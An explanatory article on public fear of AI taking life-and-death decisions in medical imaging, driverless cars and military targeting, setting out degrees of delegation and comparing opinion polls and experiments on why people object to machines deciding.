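# Public fear of AI making life-and-death decisions in medicine, driving and war

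## What life-and-death decisions are being handed to AI?

Public fear of AI in life-and-death roles centres on medicine, driving and war. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to recognise, predict or produce things. Many people who use it every day to write or look things up do not want it to diagnose them, drive them or choose whom a weapon strikes. All three fields involve delegated decisions, meaning choices that people once made and that machines now make, wholly or partly.

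AI's share of a decision can range from small, as when a program moves a scan to the top of a doctor's pile, to nearly total, as when a missile finds its own target. Breaking the decision into steps helps show how large that share is in a given case. Someone or something has to detect an object or an abnormality, classify it, rank it against everything else that needs attention, choose what to do about it, and act.

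### An x-ray, a pedestrian and a building

When a patient with a cough has a chest x-ray, software may already have detected and marked a patch on the image before a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans) opens it. The software may also have classified the patch, for example as a "lung nodule", a small spot that is sometimes an early cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared one such program in September 2026, according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026).

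Other software does the ranking. SimonMed (2026), a US chain of imaging centres, introduced a program that moves x-rays with a suspected fracture up the reading queue, and tracked more than 510,000 bone and joint x-rays from before the change until 2025. The average wait for a report on a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. (X-rays without a fracture came back faster too. Reordering a queue cannot do that by itself, so something else must have helped.)

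In both arrangements a radiologist still reads the image and writes the report, and doctors still decide on treatment. Some newer programs write the report themselves. Aidoc, a maker of radiology software, has an experimental program that drafts the whole report, and the company has released results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest x-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). In Europe, a program called ChestLink can issue the final report with no doctor involved, according to *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* by its maker, Oxipit.

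ChestLink does this only for images it rates as very probably normal. In a test at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, it cleared 120 of the 429 x-rays that radiologists had judged normal, or 7.8% of all the exams, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. Clearing an x-ray can still be a life-and-death decision, because a patient whose tumour the program misses goes home with a clean report.

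When a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, a car with only a warning system beeps and the driver brakes. A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver in the vehicle, does all of this itself. Its cameras, radar and laser sensors detect a shape at the kerb. Its software classifies the shape as a pedestrian rather than, say, a bin or a cyclist, predicts where that person will be over the next few seconds, compares the paths the car could take, chooses one and sends commands to the brakes and steering. Driving has so little decision support beyond the beep because braking must begin within a fraction of a second to be of any use, which leaves no time to consult a person.

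There is usually more time when the target is a building. Targeting software combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and intercepted messages, labels the building as, for instance, a communications post, and ranks it against other possible targets. It may also suggest which unit should strike and with what munition. An officer is then left to approve or reject the target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the US military using its Maven Smart System in roughly this way.

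### Degrees of delegation

Decision support is AI that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the final choice, so nothing happens unless the person acts. A machine under supervision acts on its own choice while a person watches and can stop it, so the action goes ahead unless the person steps in. When a machine acts alone, nobody is watching who could stop it before it acts.

An autonomous system is any machine that selects and takes actions without a person approving each one, whether or not someone is watching. Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person approves, watches or can stop what the machine does. This includes both an officer who approves each target and a driver who is only partly watching the motorway.

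| System | The machine's part | The person's part | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that marks or ranks scans | Detects, classifies, ranks | Reads the scan and signs the report | Decision support |
| Target-recommendation software | Detects, classifies, ranks, proposes a strike | Approves or rejects the target | Decision support |
| Driver assistance that controls steering and speed | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watches the road and takes over at once if needed | Acting under supervision |
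| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Selects the missile and fires | Watches and can cancel | Acting under supervision |
| Software that issues "normal" x-ray reports | Issues the final report on images it rates as normal | Reads all the other images | Acting alone, on those images |
| Robotaxi | Drives the whole trip | Rides in the back | Acting alone |
| Drone that hunts for targets without a radio link | Finds, selects and hits a target | Launches it | Acting alone |

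With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, and the human is there to catch its mistakes, even though the name suggests decision support.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, the human has to watch the road throughout. The car gives warnings or brief help at Level 0, controls either steering or speed at Level 1, and controls both at once at Level 2. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving. At Level 3, a human must take over on request. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the car needs no human driver within set areas and conditions, and at Level 5 those limits are removed.

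A plainer test, from *Driving Automation Definitions*, is that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* says a level applies to a feature working in particular conditions, not to the whole car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a side street.

Medicine has a different scale, which the American Medical Association (AMA) revised in May 2026. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* classes software as "assistive" if it supplies relevant data without interpreting it, "augmentative" if it produces a new measure such as a risk score, and "autonomous" if it reaches a medical interpretation by itself. But "autonomous" has three levels, and at the lowest a doctor still has to accept or reject each recommendation. At the next level, the doctor can cancel an action before it happens. At the top level, the software starts the action itself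 and continues unless a doctor steps in, though the AMA still wants doctors to review how it performs.

The Pentagon defines an "autonomous" weapon as one that can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. It calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it can engage only targets that an operator has selected. A medical program, by contrast, may be called "autonomous" even if it waits for approval.

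### Target lists and autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated it cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. An officer using target-recommendation software, however, can see the particular building before the strike. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition but lists it among the military uses of AI that carry significant risks.

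The definition covers some weapons that few people would call AI, such as landmines. It arguably also covers Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The ICRC finds that militaries typically aim the autonomous weapons they now field at missiles, radars and warships, and that almost all have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene. One reported exception is the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, select and attack a target with no operator.

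Inspecting a weapon's hardware does not settle how much of the decision to attack is left to the machine. The US company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises, and its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice the operator makes the final call on each target. Orders and software settings determine which of these three degrees of delegation applies, and this is hard to check from outside. Some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating fighters in Libya with no link to an operator, but its manufacturer disputes that it was acting autonomously.

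In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon wrongly looks for autonomy in the munition, when it now lies in the software that commands the munition. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), programs that combine sensor feeds, assign targets and sequence the firing across hundreds of platforms are already selecting and engaging targets in practice.

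They have a point wherever approval is just a click. But an officer with a target list can still look at a building and refuse to strike it, while someone launching a drone that hunts by radar signature can't do this because there is no particular target to look at yet. That difference seems to merit a separate term, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

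### What "AI decides" can mean

Public debate tends to treat these arrangements as the same thing. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Claude was already part of Maven, where, Klare reports, it helped commanders generate and rank lists of targets. A person can consistently reject fully autonomous weapons and accept AI help with targeting, or think the targeting help is more dangerous because it is already in daily use. Both positions are hard to state or dispute when both uses are called "killer AI".

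The same thing happens with cars, when "self-driving" describes both a robotaxi and a Level 2 car whose owner is supposed to be watching the road. In hospitals, someone who hears that "AI reads x-rays" may picture a diagnosis made without a doctor, when the program has only drawn a box round a shadow. The confusion can inflate a fear or hide a reason for one. A driver who believes that a Level 2 car is driving itself is probably not afraid enough.

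As for how far each field had gone by late 2026:

- In medicine, the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had reached 1,614 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), while software that reports on scans with no doctor kept to narrow jobs such as clearing normal chest x-rays and, under a new European certificate described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, normal breast scans.
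- On the roads, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running robotaxis in 14 US cities with a fleet of more than 4,000 vehicles, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026), after more than 220 million driverless miles by Waymo's (2026) own count, and Tesla was offering driverless rides in several cities.
- In war, target-recommendation software was in heavy use, autonomous weapons mostly fired at objects with a human watching, and the Pentagon had announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

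### Fear, discomfort and opposition

Survey questions about AI making these decisions are worded in several ways, and the answers are often all reported as fear. Fear is an emotion about an expected harm, such as dying in a driverless car. Discomfort is milder, and a patient may feel uneasy about software reading a scan without expecting it to get the scan wrong, perhaps because nobody can ask it how it reached its conclusion. Opposition is a judgement about what the law, a hospital or an army should permit.

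People can be uncomfortable with a technology without fearing it or wanting it stopped, and they can oppose it without being afraid. People who are afraid of flying rarely want to ban aeroplanes, and someone who never expects to be near a battlefield can oppose autonomous weapons without any fear of meeting one. So a poll in which most people say they would be "uncomfortable" with AI in their own care does not show that most people are frightened of it or want it stopped. A question about how "concerned" people are is harder to interpret, since a concerned person could be uncomfortable, frightened or opposed. Poll answers also don't establish what the same people will do when a robotaxi arrives.

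The fear that AI could kill all or nearly all people, or permanently take control from them, is a separate worry. A wrong diagnosis, a crash or a mistaken strike can happen while AI is still a tool doing a job that somebody gave it, and even when the harm is terrible, most of humanity is still alive and in charge.

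## How many people are afraid, and does use reduce the fear?

Most Americans and most Western Europeans tell pollsters they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. When patients can choose who reads their scan, roughly one in twenty picks AI without a doctor. About three quarters of Americans want a person to approve any killing by an AI weapon. But hardly any of the pollsters asked about fear itself, and the answers vary a great deal with how the question is worded.

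### Riding in a driverless car

In early 2017, 78% of Americans surveyed by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, the same share as in 2016 (Gajanan, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, 2017). According to Automotive Fleet, the share fell to 63% by late 2017, then rose to 73% in 2018. Between those two surveys, a self-driving Volvo killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

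AAA attributed the rise to publicity about crashes, and the timing fits. But this is one jump after one death, and the rise didn't continue. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars*, a 2019 Cars.com article, reports that year's 71% as an increase from 63%, omitting the 73% recorded in between.

Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that fear rose sharply again in a later edition. In the same edition, 22% of Americans expected driver assistance with a name like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. So some people who say they fear self-driving cars may be thinking of crashes in Level 2 cars.

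AAA also found that the share of people who would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024, a period that includes the accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Kelley Blue Book reported that the share recovered to 13% in 2025, but with 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, the rise could be mostly noise. In 2025, 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure, according to KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*. The share who were afraid was well below the 78% of 2017, but some of the drop may have come from people who would once have said "afraid" and now say "unsure".

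In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seventy-one percent said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who said "not at all". Only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. Pew's panel represents the whole adult population, so the 71% is probably the best single figure for the United States.

The polling company YouGov put a similar question to people in eight countries in autumn 2026, soon after the first robotaxis appeared in London. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* gives the results:

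| Country | Very or fairly comfortable riding | Fairly or very uncomfortable riding | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 12% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| United States | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 12% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 7% |

Poles divide almost as evenly as Singaporeans, though Auto Express treats Singapore as the outlier. YouGov's figure of 63% for Americans is eight points below Pew's. But the two polls nearly match on the strongest discomfort, with 42% of Americans "very uncomfortable" in YouGov's and 43% "not at all comfortable" in Pew's. People with milder feelings seem to answer differently depending on the options they are given.

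YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (2026) describes 73% of Britons as uneasy about driverless cars, and its table shows that 73% are uncomfortable about riding in one. Auto Express changed the figure's meaning by reporting it as discomfort with the cars "being allowed on UK roads", which is closer to opposition.

People give more favorable answers to milder questions, such as whether they are open to using robotaxis. Cox Automotive, a company that sells services to the car trade, found in 2026 that 55% of Americans were, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Yet 61% of those who had never ridden in one said that the lack of a driver made them uncomfortable. In the same survey, 64% of people who had never taken a ride wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to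 Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*.

### Jobs

Some of the resistance to driverless cars is about jobs and income inequality rather than crashes. Behram Wali, who studies urban planning at the University of California San Diego, analysed answers from 4,631 US adults. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that about 85% expected driverless cars to put people out of work. It also reported that 46% expected them to widen the gap between higher and lower incomes, while 6% thought the gap would shrink. More than 62% probably or definitely would not want to ride in one.

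The study made news in March 2026, but respondents answered in late 2021, when hardly any American city had a robotaxi service. The KPBS story omits the 2021 date, which appears in Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026).

People with more education and income were more willing to ride in self-driving cars, and they were also more likely to think that the technology would disrupt jobs and worsen inequality. This complicates Wali's argument that willingness to ride is directly tied to fears about jobs and inequality, because expecting job losses doesn't by itself stop people from riding. It may still make them want a law against the cars.

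In Britain, concern about jobs ranked above concern about safety. More than 60% of Britons in the YouGov poll expected driverless vehicles to be bad for employment, Auto Express reported, and the GMB union has called for a transition plan for taxi drivers, possibly with a fund. Safer cars give a taxi driver no reason to worry less about losing work, and may even add to the worry, because a safer robotaxi is a stronger competitor.

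### Who should read the scan?

Medical surveys usually offer an option that the driving polls leave out, which is a machine and a person working together. For Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), pollsters asked 1,021 British adults in December 2024 which way of reading scans came closest to their own view. The most popular answer, at 39%, was a radiologist who uses AI as a tool. Almost as many, 36%, preferred AI to work independently and a doctor to check its results afterwards. Another 13% wanted doctors to work without AI, and 5% wanted AI to work without radiologists. (The College represents radiologists, who have an obvious stake in the answer.)

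The public divides almost evenly between the two popular options, even though they delegate very different amounts of the decision. In one, the doctor does the reading, and in the other, the doctor checks an existing reading. The even split suggests that people care whether a doctor takes part and care much less about who goes first.

A much larger survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, told patients to suppose that AI was about as accurate as doctors, so that a preference for doctors would not simply reflect an assumption that AI makes more mistakes. It covers 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, who filled in the questionnaire between February and November 2023. Even so, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to make the diagnosis together, with physicians making the final decision. A further 13.6% would give both equal authority,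 6.6% wanted physicians alone, 4.4% wanted AI alone, and 2.5% wanted a joint diagnosis in which AI makes the final decision.

That last figure was 7.7% in the Global South and 2.6% in the Global North. Hospital staff handed out the forms, often in waiting rooms, and did not draw a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who filled one in, not any country's population.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults what they would rely on if it were proven that AI read scans more accurately than a human (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only 3% would rely solely on the AI, 14% solely on the human, and 81% wanted both.

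Poll respondents can easily say they want both, because they don't have to pay for a second reader or wait for one. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026) gave a starker choice to 1,534 patients at the Beaumont Breast Centre in Dublin, half of whom had come because of a symptom. Two thirds (66.1%) would prefer a radiologist to read their mammogram (a breast x-ray) even if AI were more accurate, and three quarters would prefer one even if AI were more efficient.

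*Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 518 women who came to a Dallas clinic for breast screening in 2023. Of these women, 4.4% were comfortable with AI reading mammograms alone, while 71% preferred it as a second reader. About 57% were willing to wait between several hours and a few days for a radiologist's review, and about 20% wanted an immediate result from AI.

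The same women also rated AI's skill, and their answers suggest that doubts about its accuracy don't fully explain their reluctance to rely on it. About 26% thought AI was worse than a radiologist at finding breast cancer, and 58% thought it was as good or better. Only 4.4% would accept AI alone, so at least half of all the women thought it was as good or better but still did not want it used by itself. If AI reported an abnormality, 89% would ask for a radiologist's review, while 51% would ask for AI's review if a radiologist reported one. Only 15% of the clinic's patients took part, and two thirds of those had a college degree, so these results don't represent Texans in general.

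Acceptance of AI alone was higher among 1,041 patients at an Irish radiology department. Silverberg reported from a radiology conference in 2025 that 20.4% of them would accept AI as the sole reader if it was quicker or more accurate. The way the question was asked may partly explain this, since patients in both Irish surveys judged AI alone and AI with a radiologist separately and could accept both.

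| Survey | Who answered | Accept or prefer AI alone | Accept or prefer AI with a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | US adults, 2026 | 3% | 81% |
| *Multinational Attitudes* | Patients in 43 countries, 2023 | 4% | 89% |
| Ozcan and colleagues | Screening patients in Dallas, 2023 | 4% | 71% |
| Royal College of Radiologists | British adults, 2024 | 5% | 75% |
| Singh and colleagues | Breast clinic patients in Dublin, 2024 | 10% | 61% |
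| Silverberg | Radiology patients in Ireland | 20% | 67% |

In *Multinational Attitudes*, 42.9% of patients agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, and about 30% disagreed. Only 4.4% of the same patients chose AI alone, but this doesn't mean that almost nobody trusts medical AI. A person can trust an AI and still prefer a doctor when one is available. Which answer matters depends on whether the patient has access to a doctor.

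Sick people are warier of medical AI. Of the patients in very good health, 50.4% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health, a small group of about 200 people. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists found a similar but smaller difference. Among adults with a long-term condition, 32% were comfortable with AI in healthcare and 34% were uncomfortable, compared with 41% and 28% of healthy adults. Polls of the general public, most of whom are well, will therefore understate the wariness of the people who will have the most scans.

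### Weapons

On weapons, pollsters mostly ask what the military should be allowed to do. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) covered 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned it. Overall, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and the figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. Three quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

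The "yet" leaves room for AI to improve, and only 13% of respondents opposed even US research into AI-controlled weapons. Another 49% wanted the United States to research them without deploying them, and just 21% wanted it to develop and deploy them.

Morning Consult asked again in early March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% of 2,200 adults supported a rule that a human operator must approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill, and 12% opposed it. Yet 29% of the same sample, more than twice the share who opposed the rule, agreed that AI weapons should be able to take a life without a human making the final decision. The most likely explanation is that the second question was badly designed, which makes the 73% the safer figure. That question began "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or no, but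 offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

Opinion was much closer when Quinnipiac University asked about the military "using AI to select military targets", with 51% opposed and 36% in favour. The parties also no longer agreed, with 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats in favour.

Respondents may have taken "select" to mean either decision support or an autonomous weapon, so a Republican could support it and still want a human to make the final decision. All three polls are American, and people who live where the weapons strike may well feel differently.

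### Comparing the three fields

A fair comparison would need one survey that put diagnosis, driving and weapons to the same people in the same words. There doesn't seem to be one. The nearest is a YouGov survey of 2,500 US adults from March 2026, described in CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. Most respondents were uncomfortable with AI making medical diagnoses and with AI driving their taxis. (They felt the same about AI doing their taxes, so a threat to life can't be the whole explanation.)

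The military question in that survey was about analysing data and intelligence, which is very different from choosing whom to strike. Still, people who didn't want AI to drive their taxi were more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. These polls probably partly reflect people's general attitude to AI.

In separate polls, about 3% of Americans would rely on AI alone for a scan, about 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable in a driverless car, and 21% would deploy AI-controlled weapons. Because the polls asked about different things (reliance, comfort and deployment), these figures don't reliably show that Americans are more willing to accept AI in weapons than in medical scans.

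That is almost certainly an effect of the questions. People asked about scans could choose a doctor and AI together, and nearly all did, but people asked about cars had no such option. Among the 43-country patients, 4% favoured AI when asked which arrangement they preferred, and 43% did when asked whether they would trust it. That gap is wider than any gap between fields.

Most people prefer to have a person involved when pollsters offer that option, roughly 60% to 90% for medical scans and 73% to 79% for lethal force. Driving has no close equivalent, although most Americans in the Cox survey still wanted the option to take the wheel.

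### Does a ride change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with doing so. Pew Research Center found that 40% of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had never done so. In a University of Texas survey of 8,567 people, past riders were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone, and experience was the strongest predictor of comfort, according to the TBD National Center.

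Lower fear among people who have ridden in a driverless car doesn't prove that riding reduces fear, because riders chose to ride, and people already keen on the cars were very likely the first to try one. Pew's numbers show how much of the difference this could explain.

Out of every 1,000 American adults, about 50 have ridden in a driverless car, and 20 of those (40%) are highly comfortable with it. About 47 of the other 950 (5%) are also highly comfortable. The total is 67, which matches Pew's overall figure of 7%.

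Suppose that no ride ever changed anyone's mind, and the same 67 people were already enthusiasts before the first robotaxi arrived. If 20 of them had since taken a ride, along with 30 of the 933 others, Pew would have got the same result. Enthusiasts would need to be about nine times as likely as everyone else to have tried one. That is plausible for a service that runs in a limited number of cities and that 71% of people don't want to use.

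Rides may still have an effect, but the gap between 40% and 5% doesn't show how large it is. The 40% figure also means that most people who have been in a driverless car are still not very comfortable with the idea of riding in one.

Cox Automotive's survey is better evidence because riders reported how their own views had changed. According to Marketplace, 83% said their view of autonomous vehicles improved after a ride. Enthusiasts signing up first could not alone explain this result, because someone who loved the idea both before and after a ride would report no change. Riding therefore probably does improve people's views, at least among those willing to try it.

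The size of this change in opinion is hard to judge because the riders were recalling what they used to think, and people are not very good at that. It is also unclear who these riders were. In the Cox survey, 18% of Americans said they had used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News, compared with 5% in Pew's. Either the samples differ a great deal or some of Cox's respondents were counting rides in something else.

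A proper test would recruit people at random, including those who hate the idea, offer free rides to half of them, and question everyone before and after. None of these surveys did that. Even in such a test, the most frightened people, whose reactions matter most, might turn down the ride.

Surveys about medicine also don't establish whether familiarity makes people more accepting of AI, because people who already like a technology are more likely to read about it and take jobs in it. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 76% of British adults who were very familiar with AI were comfortable with its use in healthcare, compared with 40% of adults overall, and concluded that more information brings more acceptance. In *Multinational Attitudes*, 83% of self-described AI experts had a positive view of AI in medicine, compared with 38% of patients who had never heard of AI. *Patient and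 staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews and focus groups to study views of a chest x-ray program in Glasgow over time. Such studies can trace how opinions form around a program people have encountered, but they can't measure how common each opinion is.

### Everyday use

People who use AI every day are almost as likely to worry about it as people in general. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of US adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. In its online survey of 5,154 people, half described themselves as worried about AI, compared with 48% of daily users.

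Daily use doesn't seem to go with much more knowledge either. Of the daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when asked to mark 12 statements as accurate or inaccurate, they got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for everyone. This is another reason to be cautious about the British figures on familiarity, which rely on people's own estimates.

Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide, unsupervised, who gets priority for a medical procedure. The result was the same for hiring, loans, college admission and parole. People were somewhat more willing to let AI assist, though 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, would exclude it altogether. Patients object less to AI reading scans, possibly because that seems like a technical job, whereas choosing who waits for treatment seems like a judgement about people.

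People have become less open to medical AI as its use has grown. In January 2026, 42% of 1,007 US adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, according to SSRS, which ran the poll for Ohio State University's medical centre. Yet 51% of adults in the same survey said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional, according to Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026). Two months later, however, only 20% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said they had used AI tools for medical advice at all.

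The two figures can't both be right unless the two groups of respondents understood the questions very differently, and the 51% should carry less weight until another survey finds something similar. Even by the lower figure, one in five American adults has asked AI for the kind of help that most say they want from a doctor. They may see no conflict, since someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can still ignore the answer.

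Americans have come to rate AI's skill at driving and giving medical advice more highly, but their overall view of AI has recently worsened. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI was worse than people at driving fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to people. Over the last year of that period, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, almost back to its 2023 level.

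The change was largest among adults under 30, who went from 36% to 47% in a year. In the Quinnipiac University poll, members of Generation Z, born from 1997 on, use AI to look things up more than any other generation, and 69% of them oppose the military using it to select targets, compared with 32% of people born before 1946. Younger Americans differ from older ones in many other ways, including politics, so using AI may have little to do with their opposition, but it has not made them more willing to let AI choose targets.

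## Why do people object to a machine deciding, even when it decides well?

Polls can show how many people object to a machine making a decision, but they rarely isolate what people object to. An experiment can get closer by telling two groups the same story and changing only who decides. Bigman and Gray (2018) did this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* for driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes, with American and Canadian participants recruited online.

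In their first study, 242 participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make those decisions in a new car model, and half that a computer program would. They rated how appropriate this was, whether that driver or program should decide, and whether they wanted it forbidden. On the combined scale from 1 to 5, the human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80.

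This gap was 1.60 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person judging the human driver would give a higher rating than a person judging the program about 87 times in 100.

Still, the program's average rating of 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, so the average participant was closer to undecided about it than hostile. Much of the gap between the program and human drivers comes from very high approval of the human drivers, whom everyone is used to.

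### When the machine gets it right

Participants in the driving study may have assumed that a program would crash more often. To rule this out, Bigman and Gray told people how the decision turned out. In their medical story, a car has hit a boy called Jason. He will probably be paralysed for life without an operation, but the operation has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Jason dies in one study and recovers in another.

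| Decision | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, the boy dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, the boy recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes together | 3.53 | 1.90 |

Both the doctor and the machine scored higher when their decisions succeeded, but a gap remained. HealthComp scored 2.71 for a decision that saved the boy, slightly less than the doctor scored for the same decision when it killed him. (These scores come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions, so the comparison is only suggestive.) Success didn't significantly narrow the gap in the drone strike either, where the missile killed the terrorist and left a few civilians with minor injuries.

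People don't seem to want machines to choose differently from humans. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked participants about a missile strike that would stop a suicide bombing but might kill a child. Between 80% and 83% thought the strike should go ahead, whether a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone was deciding. People can apparently agree with a machine's decision and still object to a machine making it.

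### Thinking and feeling

Bigman and Gray explain the objection by mind perception, the extent to which people believe something can think and feel. They call thinking "agency", which includes planning and foresight, and feeling "experience", which includes pain, fear and compassion. In the parole study, participants rated the computer's agency at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for a human committee, and its experience at 1.20, compared with 3.70. On this account, people want whoever decides about a life to understand the decision and feel what is at stake.

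Some of the evidence comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one gap (here, in permissibility) goes along with another (in perceived mind). When Jason died, no significant gap in permissibility remained after accounting for the difference in perceived mind. Part of the gap remained in the parole study and in the drone study with both outcomes. When Jason recovered, only the thinking side of perceived mind made a significant contribution.

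Mediation analysis can't establish whether people's low opinion of the machine's mind came before their objection to it deciding. In the surgery and drone studies, participants judged whether the machine should decide and then rated its mind, so some may have rated its mind lower because they already disliked the idea of it deciding.

A stronger test is to change how much mind people perceive in a machine and see whether their approval changes too. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it did. The expressive version scored higher for feeling (1.95 versus 1.14), but its permissibility score was only slightly higher (2.43 versus 2.29), a difference that could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings also unnerves people, which would cancel any gain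 in approval. A simpler possibility is that few participants believed the machine had feelings, since 1.95 is still very low.

The results were clearer for a human. A colonel who orders a drone strike received a permissibility score of 2.71 when described as poor at thinking and 3.27 when described as good at it. He scored 2.76 when described as having little capacity for feeling and 3.24 when described as having a lot. So people do care about the mind of whoever decides, but the recording gave little sign that a machine can win approval by sounding as if it has a mind.

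Many people don't accept that a machine can make moral decisions at all. In the first study by Malle and colleagues, 29% of participants who read about an AI rejected the idea, with comments such as "it's a machine". Among those who read about an autonomous drone, 51% rejected it.

### Advice, track records and familiarity

People are much more willing to let a machine advise a doctor than decide alone. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. A similar share of patients and poll respondents to the 4% who chose HealthComp would have AI read a scan alone.

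Giving a person the power to cancel the machine's decision may not reassure people in the same way. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, presented 18 kinds of decision, and told some participants that a human could override the computer. This made no significant difference to whether they preferred a computer or a human. People seem to want a person to make the decision, which is more than having someone nearby who could stop it. (Whether either arrangement prevents mistakes is a separate matter.)

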